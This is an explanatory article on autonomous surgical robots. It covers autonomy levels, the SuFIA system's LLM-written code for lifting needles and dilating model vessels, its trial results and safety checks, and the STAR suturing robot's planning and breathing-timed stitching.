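# Autonomous surgical robots that suture and dilate vessels: safety and oversight when text commands direct the robot

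## Surgical robots, autonomy and instructions in words

A surgical robot is a motorized machine that moves instruments in or on a patient's body. Most surgical robots in hospitals are teleoperated, meaning that a surgeon at a console makes every movement and the robot reproduces it. Research groups have also built robots that perform parts of an operation on their own, such as passing a suture needle from one arm to the other or pulling open the rim of a blood vessel, and some of these take instructions in ordinary words. A surgeon who types "pick up the needle" no longer controls the path of the gripper. Software has to match the word "needle" to the right object in the camera image, a step roboticists call grounding, then choose a safe path and detect a failed grip. The surgeon still needs a way to stop the robot before a mistake injures tissue.

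### Teleoperation, and what software has to replace

The most widely used surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon watches the camera picture at a console and moves hand controllers, and the robot's arms at the operating table follow those movements. The robot cannot act without an operator's input (*Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, a 2024 review). Software may scale the movement down, so that centimetres of hand travel become millimetres at the instrument's tip. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) classes this motion scaling as no autonomy, because the output is the movement the surgeon wanted. Operating from a distance does not make the robot autonomous either. In 2026 a surgeon in Florida teleoperated a robot from 35 miles away to remove a patient's prostate, the first reported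 operation of its kind in the United States according to WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026).

A surgeon at the console often corrects small errors without thinking about it. If the gripper stops a millimetre short of the needle, the surgeon sees the gap and moves the gripper further. A program does this only if someone has built the correction in. Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues (2024), in *SuFIA*, had this problem with the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci that software can control. Its arms run on cables, and the gripper did not always reach the position the code specified. Their software often recovered by replanning, but it did not steer the gripper continuously, and the robot could drop the needle in complicated handovers.

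### The scale from 0 to 5

Yang and colleagues proposed the six levels of autonomy for medical robots shown in the table, as "one possible framework" to start a discussion. Engineers already had a numbered scale for self-driving cars. The Level 3 example comes from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. The other examples follow Yang and colleagues.

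| Level | Division of work | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon makes every movement | A teleoperated robot, with or without motion scaling |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains the instrument | "Virtual fixtures", software barriers that keep an instrument within a permitted region |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task, watches and intervenes if necessary | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
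| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot works out a strategy, the surgeon chooses or approves it, and the robot carries it out | Milling bone for a joint implant to a plan made for that patient |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates under a senior surgeon; the FDA had cleared none by the end of 2023 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot that performs entire operations; none exists |

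The surgeon's role changes most between Levels 1 and 2, where continuous control is replaced by discrete commands to start and perhaps stop the robot. The 2022 paper *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a finer division of the work, taken from an international technical report on medical equipment, into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. At Level 2 the robot takes over only the execution. At Level 3 it also generates the plan, and the surgeon only selects and monitors.

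Authors assign the autonomy levels differently. Lee and colleagues put robots under continuous surgeon control at Level 1, while Yang and colleagues put them at Level 0. *Surgery 4.0*, from August 2026, classes bone milling as Level 4, where Lee and colleagues found no robots. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, says the robots at Level 3 can suture, but the three that Lee and colleagues list there mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The phrase "supervised autonomy" also varies in meaning. Some authors use it as the name of Level 3, while others, including Moghani and colleagues, apply it to any robot that carries out a task by itself while a human approves, watches and can stop it. The wider meaning is more useful here because it specifies the human's role.

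A robot's level of autonomy also does not measure how dangerous it is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure, and their own list illustrates this. They place a hair-transplant robot at Level 3 and CorPath GRX at Level 2, although CorPath GRX uses automated movements to help doctors steer instruments through the arteries of the heart, where a mistake could kill the patient.

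### Sub-task, step and procedure

How much of an operation a robot can do matters as much as its level of autonomy. A sub-task is a short action, such as lifting a needle. A step has its own surgical purpose, such as clipping and cutting the duct that drains the gallbladder. A procedure is the whole operation, such as removing the gallbladder. Reports often do not distinguish clearly between the three. For example, Nordqvist (2026) writes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that the research robot SRT-H completed a gallbladder-removal procedure on organs outside the body. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with SRT-H's, refer more carefully in *Open-H-Embodiment* to "portions" of that operation.

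The difference is large because each step adds another chance to fail. Nelson and colleagues break one complete stitch, from needle to cut thread, into 29 sub-tasks. If a robot succeeded at each sub-task 95% of the time, with independent failures and no second attempts, it would complete about 23% of stitches (0.95^29).

### What it takes to sew

For a simpler test on a silicone pad, Nelson and colleagues divide suturing into five movements: needle pickup, handover, throw, extraction and knot-tying. All five are awkward for a machine. A suture needle is thin, shiny and curved, so the robot has to find it and turn its gripper to suit the curve. The arm that picks up the needle is often badly placed to sew with it, so one gripper must pass it to the other while both briefly hold it. The throw drives the point in on one side of the wound and out on the other. The wrist has to rotate so that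 the needle follows its own arc, because a straight push would drag the shaft sideways through the tissue and enlarge the hole. In extraction, a gripper takes the emerging point and pulls the needle and thread through, leaving a tail long enough to tie. To tie the knot, the robot wraps the thread around an instrument, catches the tail, pulls the loop tight and repeats.

An anastomosis joins two ends of a vessel or bowel with sutures, which means repeating most of this around a ring. The join leaks if the stitches are too far apart, and a stitch that catches the opposite wall can close the channel.

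### Two things called vessel dilation

To dilate a vessel is to widen it, and surgeons do this in two quite different ways.

One way to dilate an open vessel is to grip its rim and pull, for instance to make room for a tube. Moghani and colleagues simulate this with a soft model vessel. A clamp holds the vessel at two points while the robot grips the rim at a third and pulls backward. On living tissue, this can cause damage at and near the rim. The jaws can crush the wall or tear its edge, the pull can split the vessel lengthwise, and damage to the inner lining encourages clotting. Moghani and colleagues count a trial as a success if the vessel opens fully, a criterion that does not account for damage to the wall.

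The other way is to inflate a balloon inside the vessel. A doctor threads a thin tube, the catheter, through the arteries to a narrowed stretch and expands the balloon there, often leaving a metal mesh (a stent) to hold the passage open. The balloon pushes outward along its whole length. It can tear the inner layer of the vessel wall away from the rest, which doctors call a dissection, or rupture the wall altogether, causing bleeding that is out of direct sight. The hand movements are simpler than in sewing. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, reduce catheter work to twisting, pushing and pulling a wire or tube in response to x-ray pictures. Showing that a robot can pull on a vessel's rim is therefore not evidence that it can use a balloon, or vice versa.

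### From a phrase to a movement

Engineers have found three ways to turn an instruction in words into the motion of an instrument. They differ mainly in what comes between the instruction and the motion, and therefore in what a surgeon could inspect before the robot moves.

A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, can write a program. In SuFIA, a system by Moghani and colleagues, the LLM is given a list of functions. One returns the position and orientation of a named object, others move, rotate, open or close a gripper, and one gives control back to the surgeon. When told to "pick up the needle", the LLM replies with a plan in words and a few lines of Python that call these functions. Separate camera software supplies the coordinates, so the grounding happens outside the LLM, and an error in them can make an otherwise sensible program go wrong. If the camera software cannot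 find the object, the LLM is instructed to return control to the surgeon, which is called a handback. A person can check the code before it runs, if somebody in the operating room has the time and training.

A planner can also pass short phrases to a separate motion model. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a system by imitation learning, in which a robot learns to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. Their project page describes two policies, which are trained rules that map what the robot senses to what it does next. The high-level policy plans the task, and the low-level policy generates the robot's path. The robot produces the phrases itself. A supervisor can read them and object, but a correct phrase does not guarantee a correct movement.

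The most direct route is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. RT-2, an early general-purpose example, encodes movements as text so that it can apply what it learned from the web to robot control. *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposed a surgical version before anyone had built one on a large scale. In this proposal, the surgeon types a command, and the model acts while its confidence stays high and returns control when it drops. The design depends on how well confidence is measured, and the paper suggests using conformal prediction. This method calibrates the model's uncertainty on held-out data and gives a set of likely answers instead of one. A set with several conflicting actions is a reason to ask for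 help.

Results so far are uneven. In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) trained four general-purpose VLAs on simulated surgical tasks and ran each task 50 times per model. The best model placed a clip on the designated part of a vessel in 72% of trials, but none picked up a needle in more than 10%. One model also grasped gauze noticeably less often when the researchers replaced "pick up" with "lift" in the instruction. Training on surgical data helps. GR00T-H, the VLA that Nelson and colleagues trained on recordings from medical robots, finished all five suturing movements on the silicone pad in 5 of 20 attempts, while the three models they compared it with never did. Suturing needs two arms that work together, but *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier medical VLAs mostly moved a single arm or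 concentrated on perception.

### The ladder of evidence

None of these figures comes from a patient, and they come from more than one kind of test. Nelson and colleagues sort their recordings into five settings: simulation, phantom, ex vivo tissue, living animal and patient. In that order, the settings also make a reasonable scale for judging results.

Simulation costs little money and harms nobody, but it can make tasks easier than they are in reality. The physics engine behind SurgVLA-Bench handles rigid bodies better than soft ones, so Sun and colleagues replaced simulated contact with a rule that counts an object as held once the gripper meets certain conditions of position and movement. Schmidgall and colleagues say that simulators model tearing, cutting and stretching badly, and these are what matter when a robot sews a vessel or pulls on its rim.

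A phantom is an artificial model of tissue, such as the silicone pad. Phantom tests involve real motors, cameras and cable slack, but the material does not bleed. Ex vivo tests use tissue removed from the body, which stretches and tears more like living tissue but has no pulse or breathing to move it. In vivo tests on living animals add motion and bleeding, and injuries have consequences for the animal. Patients can also have disease, scars from earlier operations and unexpected anatomy.

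The dataset of Nelson and colleagues contains 780 hours of data, including 3 from living animals and 499 from operations on patients, mostly with the Versius, a commercial teleoperated robot. The patient hours are training data and do not test whether a robot can operate by itself.

The small number of trials is a separate weakness at every level. On pork belly, GR00T-H picked up the needle in all 10 attempts, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 31%, by the interval in Nelson and colleagues' error bars. The same robot succeeded in only 2 and 3 of 10 attempts at the two thread-cutting sub-tasks.

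### In hospitals in late 2026

Surgeons still control the operation. In April 2026 Nelson and colleagues described surgical robots as almost entirely dependent on real-time teleoperation, and in July Yang, Kang and their co-authors judged that artificial intelligence in robotic surgery still mainly aided clinicians and had not fundamentally changed practice. *Surgery 4.0* points to exceptions, including lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone and machines that deliver focused radiation to the brain, which all follow a programmed sequence while a clinician supervises. In these cases the clinician settles the plan beforehand, and the target keeps its shape far better than a vessel wall does under a needle.

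## SuFIA: typed instructions to lift a needle and dilate a vessel

SuFIA (Surgical First Interactive Autonomy Assistant) uses an LLM to write the program that moves the robot. Moghani and colleagues presented it in 2024 as the first system to guide surgical sub-tasks through natural language. Engineers had automated sub-tasks before, but usually with a separate program or trained network for each one. SuFIA uses the same LLM for all of them (OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in the main experiments) and gives it no ready-made movements or example programs. In principle, a surgeon could therefore ask for something that no engineer had prepared. Requests can cover a whole sub-task or a single movement, such as shifting the needle 1 cm to the left.

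Vessel dilation had the lowest success rate of the four sub-tasks that Moghani and colleagues simulated. Its command is also the clearest example of how the surgeon and the software divide the work.

### From the sentence to the pull

The command for pulling open the clamped model vessel begins "Grasp the vessel from its leftmost side with robot 0". The rest specifies a grip 15 mm below the left point and a 5 mm pull backward and to the left, without letting go.

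SuFIA sends the command to the LLM along with a standing prompt, which Moghani and colleagues adapted from other researchers' prompt for general-purpose robot arms. The prompt describes the LLM's role, followed by four parts. The first lists the functions that the LLM may call, with a short description of each. The second gives the state of the robot's arms and the directions of the coordinate axes. The third contains instructions for writing and formatting the code, and the fourth adds advice that tends to improve an LLM's output, such as to reason step by step.

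For vessel dilation, the LLM's plan had six to eight steps. The LLM cannot write the whole program at once because it does not yet have the vessel's location, so it first has to call `detect_object` with the object's name.

The separate vision software behind `detect_object` finds the pixels that belong to the named object, uses the depth image to turn them into points in space, and fits a box around the points to get the object's position and orientation. For a needle, it also fits a circle and proposes places to grip. The software prints the results as text, and the LLM must then copy the relevant numbers into its next piece of code. Weaker models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open models Mixtral, CodeLlama and Llama 2, failed to lift a needle, often because they wrote code as if `detect_object` passed its result straight to the program.

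Invented coordinates illustrate the remaining arithmetic. Suppose the left point of the vessel is at (40, 0, 50) in millimetres, where the first number increases to the right and the last increases upward. A grip 15 mm lower is at (40, 0, 35), and a 5 mm pull straight to the left ends at (35, 0, 35). The program has to open the jaws, turn them to suit the rim, move them to the grip point, close them, and move them to the end point while still closed. Moghani and colleagues do not print the program from a dilation trial, but their function list provides these operations.

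The prompt also encourages the LLM to call `verify_object`, which compares an object's observed position with its expected one. If they differ, the LLM makes a new plan. To hand back control, the LLM calls `transfer_control`, which it should also do if it cannot work out how to continue.

### How much the surgeon had to specify

The command specifies the arm, the side of the vessel, the height of the grip, and the direction and length of the pull, so the LLM has far less to infer than it would from "dilate the vessel". To write it, the surgeon has to know which spot the software will treat as the left point and that the jaws should go 15 mm below it. At a console, the surgeon would judge that distance by eye while moving the jaws.

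When Moghani and colleagues tried a plainer request, asking SuFIA simply to dilate the vessel, the LLM sometimes added a step that lifted the vessel to clear it from the table. The lift was unnecessary because the clamp already held the vessel upright, and it would put an extra pull on the wall of a real vessel. Telling the LLM about the clamp removed the step. Shunt insertion, in which the robot puts a small tube into a larger model vessel, also needed extra instructions, to lift the tube by only 8 mm and to move it horizontally.

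A person could see from the clamp that the vessel was fixed, but the LLM could not because it planned from text and coordinates. Moghani and colleagues tried GPT-4 Vision, which accepts pictures, and it correctly described a vertical yellow tube on the right of the image. But they found it unreliable for locating small objects and left it out of the remaining experiments.

### Ten trials of each task

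Moghani and colleagues ran each task 10 times. The table shows their results and a 95% interval for each success rate, calculated from their counts. Planning failures are errors in the LLM's plan, and execution failures are errors in carrying it out.

| Task | Setting | Successes | 95% interval | Planning failures | Execution failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle lift | Simulation | 10 of 10 | 69.2–100% | 0 | 0 |
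| Needle handover | Simulation | 9 of 10 | 55.5–99.7% | 1 | 0 |
| Vessel dilation | Simulation | 6 of 10 | 26.2–87.8% | 3 | 1 |
| Shunt insertion | Simulation | 7 of 10 | 34.8–93.3% | 3 | 0 |
| Needle lift | Physical robot, phantom | 10 of 10 | 69.2–100% | 0 | 0 |
| Needle handover | Physical robot, phantom | 5 of 10 | 18.7–81.3% | 2 | 3 |

Six successes in 10 trials do not establish a success rate of 60%. A robot that succeeds half the time in the long run will often succeed six times in 10, and so will one that succeeds 70% of the time. The exact binomial interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. It assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same unknown probability of success, p. The probability of exactly k successes in 10 is then

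P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which six or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 26%. The upper end is the value at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 88%. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

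On this evidence, SuFIA's success rate at dilating the simulated vessel could be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. The trials also cannot show that dilation is harder than a needle handover, because six successes on one task and nine on the other could easily be due to chance. With 30 successes in 50 trials, the range would narrow to roughly 45% to 74%.

The interval covers only chance variation within one set-up. The simulator also made the task easier by giving `detect_object` the exact pixels that belonged to the vessel, so the grounding was perfect. On the physical robot, Moghani and colleagues had to train a network to find the needle. They tried only the two needle tasks there, on a suturing phantom wrapped in blue cloth, and did not test vessel dilation. The physical handover was easier than the simulated one in one respect, because the needle always started in the same place.

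### What went wrong at the rim

All three planning failures in vessel dilation happened because the LLM's program did not rotate the gripper correctly for the rim. To hold the rim, the gripper needs one jaw inside the vessel and the other outside. If it is off by a quarter turn, the jaws close alongside the vessel wall and may catch nothing, or only a fold of the wall.

The typed command specified where to grip and which direction to pull, but not the rotation. The surgeon had left that to the LLM, which got it wrong even though it had the vessel's correct position. A longer command could specify the angle, but the surgeon would then be programming the robot in English and would have to know the correct angle in the software's coordinates.

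Including a number in the command does not guarantee a correct program either. The three failures in shunt insertion came from miscalculated lift heights, although the command specified a lift of 8 mm. Plan length seems to have mattered less than geometry. A simulated handover took 14 to 16 steps, about twice as many as dilation, and still succeeded nine times.

The physical handover failed more often in execution than in planning. Its three execution failures are consistent with the dVRK's cable errors, which matter more in a handover than in a lift because two grippers have to meet on the same thin needle.

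### The same task without a language model

*Automating Vascular Shunt Insertion with the dVRK Surgical Robot* (Dharmarajan, Panitch and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier program that dilated a physical model vessel without an LLM. The team built it for emergencies in which an injury cuts an artery in a limb. Surgeons can bridge the gap with a shunt, a temporary tube that restores blood flow until someone can repair the vessel, but they may have to stretch the end of the vessel to get the tube in. Two members of the team, William Panitch and Ken Goldberg, later worked on SuFIA.

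Their program calculates the geometry that the surgeon had to type in SuFIA. A trained network marks the vessel's rim in the camera image, and the software fits a circle to the corresponding 3D points. It chooses a grip point on the circle equidistant from the two points where clamps hold the vessel. The first arm approaches from 5 mm away so that its open jaws do not hit the vessel wall. It then pulls outward by two-thirds of the circle's diameter, or about 10 mm for the 15 mm phantom, at no more than a quarter of the robot's top speed.

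A formula also sets the gripper's orientation. One axis is perpendicular to the plane of the rim, another points outward from the circle's centre through the grip point, and the third is at right angles to both. The program therefore could not omit the step of turning the gripper, as SuFIA's LLM did in three of its 10 trials. Faulty depth data or a badly calibrated arm could still put the grip in the wrong place.

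In 160 trials that included dilation, the robot failed to grip or pull the rim three or four times (Dharmarajan and colleagues classify one failure differently in their text and their table). That is a much better record than SuFIA's, and it comes from a physical robot. The comparison is unfair to SuFIA in one way, because this program can do only this task and could not lift a needle on request. It assumes a circular rim, two clamps in place and a shunt already in the second gripper.

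The shunt trials also show that dilation alone may not be enough to insert a tube. A loose tube, 8 mm across, went into the phantom in all 20 trials without dilation. A tight one, 14 mm across, never went in without dilation, and went in only once in 20 trials with dilation alone. When the robot also twisted the tube as it pushed, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. With the vessel tilted by 30 degrees, that fell to 10 of 20. SuFIA's dilation test ends once the vessel is open, so it doesn't cover insertion, where the robot in the shunt trials had the most trouble.

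Neither system measured the force on the vessel wall. Dharmarajan and colleagues limited the speed to reduce the risk of tearing, because the force at the instrument's tip is hard to measure accurately. They used the neck of a latex balloon as the vessel, with an opening 15 mm wide. The maker of one clinical shunt recommends it for vessels of 3 to 5 mm, at most a third of that width. A balloon can also stretch a long way without damage, so 10 mm of travel that suits the balloon may be far too much for an artery.

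### Waiting for the model

A physical needle handover with SuFIA took 61.4 seconds on average. LLM calls, including those made during sensing and re-planning, took 25.5 seconds of that, or about 42%. By comparison, Dharmarajan and colleagues' robot usually completed a whole trial, with both dilation and shunt insertion, in about 14 seconds.

SuFIA reads an object's position, waits for the LLM to write code, and then sends the gripper to the coordinates in that code. In a living patient, breathing or bleeding may shift the tissue during this delay, leaving the coordinates out of date. SuFIA then has to read the position again and get new code from the LLM.

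Moghani and colleagues expected that smaller open models, running on a computer in the operating room, would soon cut the delay. Local models would also avoid sending sensitive medical information to an outside server. LLMs have become far more capable since 2024, but *ModuLoop* (2026), which uses them to write control code for general-purpose robot arms, still reports a noticeable wait when the model generates a complete program.

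### When the software is confidently wrong

Moghani and colleagues demonstrate SuFIA's two safety measures, re-planning and handback, with an example of each. In the first, they moved a needle while the simulated robot was trying to pick it up. The check found that the needle was not in the expected place, and the LLM wrote a new plan that succeeded. In the second, they asked SuFIA to find the suturing site. The vision software found no object of that name, so the LLM returned control to the surgeon.

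In both examples, the software can detect the error because the needle is visibly in the wrong place or the search finds nothing. The three failures at the vessel rim were different, because the vision software had found the vessel and the LLM had a complete but wrong plan. Moghani and colleagues do not report how often either safety measure was triggered across the experiments, or how often one should have been and was not.

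One reason to expect such gaps is that the LLM itself has to call `verify_object` and `transfer_control`. The prompt encourages these calls, but Moghani and colleagues describe no separate program that forces a check after each movement. A model that misunderstands the task may also fail to request help.

The check also depends on the expected position being correct. If the LLM confuses its units, writes a pull of 50 mm instead of 5 mm, and calculates the expected position from the same wrong number, the observed and expected positions will match and the check will pass. Even when the check catches an error, it does so after the pull, when the vessel wall may already have torn. The vessel's position also doesn't show the condition of its inner lining.

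A fixed limit in the robot's controller would deal with the 50 mm pull much better, because the controller could block any pull above a set distance or force, whatever the LLM had written. Moghani and colleagues do not describe such a limit. It would still allow a 5 mm pull on the wrong vessel.

Selecting the wrong object is a realistic concern. When Moghani and colleagues replaced the simulator's labels with LangSAM, a general-purpose program that finds objects from a description, it sometimes returned both the needle and the robot's slender arm for the word "needle". More descriptive wording, such as "small white needle", usually helped. In one case, the LLM compared the sizes of two candidates and correctly rejected the larger. This worked because there were two candidates to compare and the LLM had a rough estimate of a needle's size. Comparing sizes may not distinguish two neighbouring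 blood vessels, which can be almost the same size.

*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) addresses one part of this problem, unclear commands, where asking the surgeon a question could prevent a mistake. Asking would not have helped at the vessel rim, where the command was clear enough but the program was wrong. *RoboInspector* (2025) addresses another part, unreliable LLM-written code, in ordinary robot arms. To repair a failed program, its method gives the LLM the original instruction, the failed code and a description of what the robot did wrong. Someone or something has to produce that description, so the repair still depends on detecting the failure.

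This leaves the surgeon as the main safeguard. SuFIA shows its plan in words, which could help, but the step "grasp the rim" reads the same whether or not the code below it turns the gripper. Moghani and colleagues did not test whether a surgeon would spot a bad plan or could stop a bad pull in time.

### Giving the language model a narrower job

In some later systems, the LLM does not handle coordinates. In *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy*, Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Vision to choose the order in which a robot suctions several pools of blood. The LLM receives an image with a box around each pool, along with text describing features such as clots and active bleeding, and returns the order with reasons. A separate network, trained by trial and error in simulation, moves the suction tool and receives information only about the current pool.

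The team ran 400 simulated scenes, 100 in each of four environments. In scenes where one pool was still bleeding, the robot cleared that pool in an average of 2.6 seconds of simulated time with the LLM, compared with 7.8 seconds when the motion network chose its own route. But the robot took slightly longer with the LLM to remove 95% of all the blood. The LLM therefore helped by prioritizing the pool that was still bleeding.

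The LLM had more difficulty with clots. Without guidance, it tended to send the robot to a clotted pool early, and the robot took longer to remove the first half of the blood than it did with no LLM. The researchers fixed the order by adding a rule to the prompt that put active bleeding first, then the larger pools, and clots last. But once a person has written the rule and described the pools, a few lines of ordinary code could sort them just as well, and would do it the same way every time. Zargarzadeh and colleagues answer that fixed code cannot deal with things nobody anticipated. They tested the LLM on 10 images with a surgical tool near one of the pools. The text did not mention the tool, but the LLM detected it in eight images and took it into account.

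Waiting for the LLM to respond could also cancel out the time it saves. It saved about five seconds of simulated time on the bleeding pool, but the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 Vision is too slow for the system to run in real time. If the robot had to wait longer than five seconds for an answer, starting suction immediately would be faster. The researchers also warn that LLMs can invent information, and they propose rule-based checks, collision detection and force limits as future work.

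In a later project from the same laboratory, *Enhanced reasoning and task planning for surgical autonomy*, Zargarzadeh, Okanlawon and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the LLM's plans by giving it simple versions of a task and gradually making them harder. On a physical dVRK and in simulation, this led to more successes and fewer follow-up prompts than presenting the full task at once. The tasks were moving pegs and solving a sliding puzzle, so the result concerns planning and has little to do with soft tissue.

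Camera control suits commands in words because the robot moves a view and does not have to grip anything. *EndoNav* (Mao, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) converts a surgeon's spoken request into a description of what the camera should show inside the patient's nose and sinuses. Conventional software then plans a path that fits the anatomy. The surfaces the robot viewed overlapped by 87% and 84% with those viewed by two surgeons, and the two surgeons' views overlapped with each other by 87%. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to move the camera directly from the image and the request. On a phantom, it always stopped when told to but levelled the horizon only half the time.

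SuFIA's successor dropped the typed command. *SuFIA-BC* (Moghani, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to imitate 50 human demonstrations of each simulated task. The best network for each task lifted a needle in 88% of 50 trials, handed one over in 58% and threaded one through a suture pad in 48%. These rates are no better than SuFIA's on the two tasks that the systems share, although the set-ups differed. The best needle-lifting network averaged only 18% on four needles of other sizes and shapes. SuFIA had lifted needles of five shapes in 23 of 25 simulated trials with the simulator's labels, and in 19 of 25 with LangSAM. A program that calculates its grip from the measured needle has an advantage with unfamiliar needles, which suggests that LLM-written code is worth improving.

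### Code written before the operation

An LLM can write a robot's code before the operation, as in *AGRO-SUVIDE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which prepared a robot for debridement, the removal of dead or infected tissue from a wound. It used a coding agent, an LLM-based system that writes code, runs it and revises it based on the results. The phantom was a sticky gel containing small pieces of foam. One arm of a dVRK lifts each piece, the other cuts the strand of gel that still holds it, and the first arm drops the piece into a container.

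The agent works from a recording of one human demonstration, not a typed command. In the recording, the operator removes three pieces, and the agent divides the task into skills such as "lift" and "cut". It specifies conditions that must hold before and after each movement. For example, a lift counts as complete only when the gripper has risen by at least 29 mm. The agent then writes code for every skill, and the robot tries each one three times under human supervision. If a skill succeeds in fewer than two of the three attempts, the researchers replace its code with a network trained on human demonstrations. They had to do this for cutting and for wiping the piece off the gripper.

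This arrangement fixes two of SuFIA's weaknesses. People see the code run on the robot before anyone relies on it, and a monitoring program checks the conditions after each skill, whether or not an LLM requests it. If a check fails, the robot tries again from a slightly different position.

In physical tests, the robot removed 85% of 60 pieces, compared with 42% for a conventional hand-written program and 18% for a single network trained to do the whole task. Jin and colleagues do not name the LLM behind their agent, so readers cannot tell how much a newer model contributed. The combination of tested code, learned movements and compulsory checks may matter more than the choice of LLM.

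Most of the remaining failures were incomplete cuts, which show that even a compulsory check can pass when it should fail. The last strand of gel was sometimes a thin, transparent film that the monitor could not detect, so the check passed. The robot then carried the piece away while it was still attached, which in a wound would pull on living tissue.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, the robot cleared all three pieces without help in 12 of 20 batches. When the operator could step in once per batch, for instance to cut a remaining strand by hand, the number rose to 19.

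## STAR and SutureBot: two ways to automate suturing

Joining two ends of bowel takes about 20 stitches, so a robot that does it has many chances to fail. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University is the senior author of two projects that automate suturing in different ways. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) measures the tissue, calculates where every stitch should go and shows the plan to an operator before it sews. SutureBot uses a network trained to imitate recordings of people sewing. A person gives it two target points, and the network works out the movements as it goes.

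STAR sews with a motorized tool that holds its own needle, while SutureBot uses ordinary grippers and must first pick up the needle. STAR completes a whole ring of stitches, with an assistant to keep the loose thread out of the way, and SutureBot makes a single stitch. Neither takes typed commands from a surgeon. STAR's operator clicks on a screen, and in SutureBot a high-level policy chooses the phrases that direct the robot, as in SRT-H, the gallbladder robot from the same research group.

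### A plan drawn on the bowel

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of STAR adapted for laparoscopic surgery, in which the instruments and camera enter the abdomen through small openings. One robot arm holds the suturing tool and another holds a pair of cameras.

A surgeon first cuts a loop of small bowel and hangs the two open ends from the abdominal wall with temporary stitches. The team then puts small dots of glue and fluorescent dye on the corners of the tissue. These markers glow in near-infrared light, and one of the two cameras can see them through blood or thin tissue. The other camera is a 3D endoscope. A projector casts stripes on the bowel, and software calculates the shape of the surface from how the stripes bend.

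The software uses the markers to determine where each row of stitches should start and end. It places stitches 3 mm apart along the measured surface and offers two plans, one with even spacing throughout and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It also checks each planned stitch and warns the operator if the tool seems likely to hit the tissue. The robot begins to sew only after the operator chooses a plan. This corresponds to Level 3 on the autonomy scale, "conditional autonomous". *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of this work, includes that term in its full title.

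After every stitch, the near-infrared camera takes a new picture. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm since the start of the plan, the software prompts the operator to start a new plan. A shift of that size is more than half the width of the tool's jaws, so the old plan would put the next stitch in the wrong place. If the markers have moved less, the operator can continue with the old plan.

Breathing also moves the bowel, so STAR times each approach to arrive during the pause at the end of a breath. It sets off at

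start time = n × T − d / v,

where T is the length of one breath, d is the distance to the tissue and v is the tool's average speed. The number n picks out the first breath that the tool can still reach in time. At 14 breaths a minute, T is about 4.3 seconds. Suppose the tool is 30 mm away and moves at 10 mm per second. It needs 3 seconds, so it sets off 1.3 seconds after the previous pause. The jaws close around the tissue, and the needle fires at the end of the next breath. This takes half a second, and the tissue stays still for just over one.

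The timing depends on recognizing the pause. Saeidi and colleagues trained a network to recognize it from the last two seconds of marker movement. The network was right for about 92% of breaths on phantoms and 90% of 60 samples from live pigs. A simpler method that compared successive video frames dropped from 76% on phantoms to 58% in the pigs.

### Against surgeons, on phantoms

The main comparison between STAR and surgeons used artificial bowel. STAR completed five joins. Four surgeons each did one by hand with laparoscopic instruments and one with a teleoperated da Vinci. A motorized stage moved the bowel to imitate breathing, and the team pulled the bowel out of shape three times during each join.

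| Measure | STAR | Teleoperated da Vinci | Manual laparoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Average spacing | 3.05 mm | 1.58 mm | 2.28 mm |
| Variation in spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Variation in bite depth | 30% | 33% | 54% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 32 minutes | 51 minutes |

Bite depth is the distance from the stitch to the edge of the tissue, and the variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. STAR's stitches were clearly more evenly spaced than the surgeons'. Its bite depth was more consistent than in manual laparoscopy but only about as consistent as with the da Vinci.

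Even spacing helps prevent leaks but doesn't guarantee a watertight join. Saeidi and colleagues told the surgeons to sew as they would in a patient, and the surgeons put their stitches closer together than STAR did. The team did not report leak pressures for the phantoms, but they pumped fluid through the phantoms in an MRI scanner and found that it flowed most smoothly through STAR's joins.

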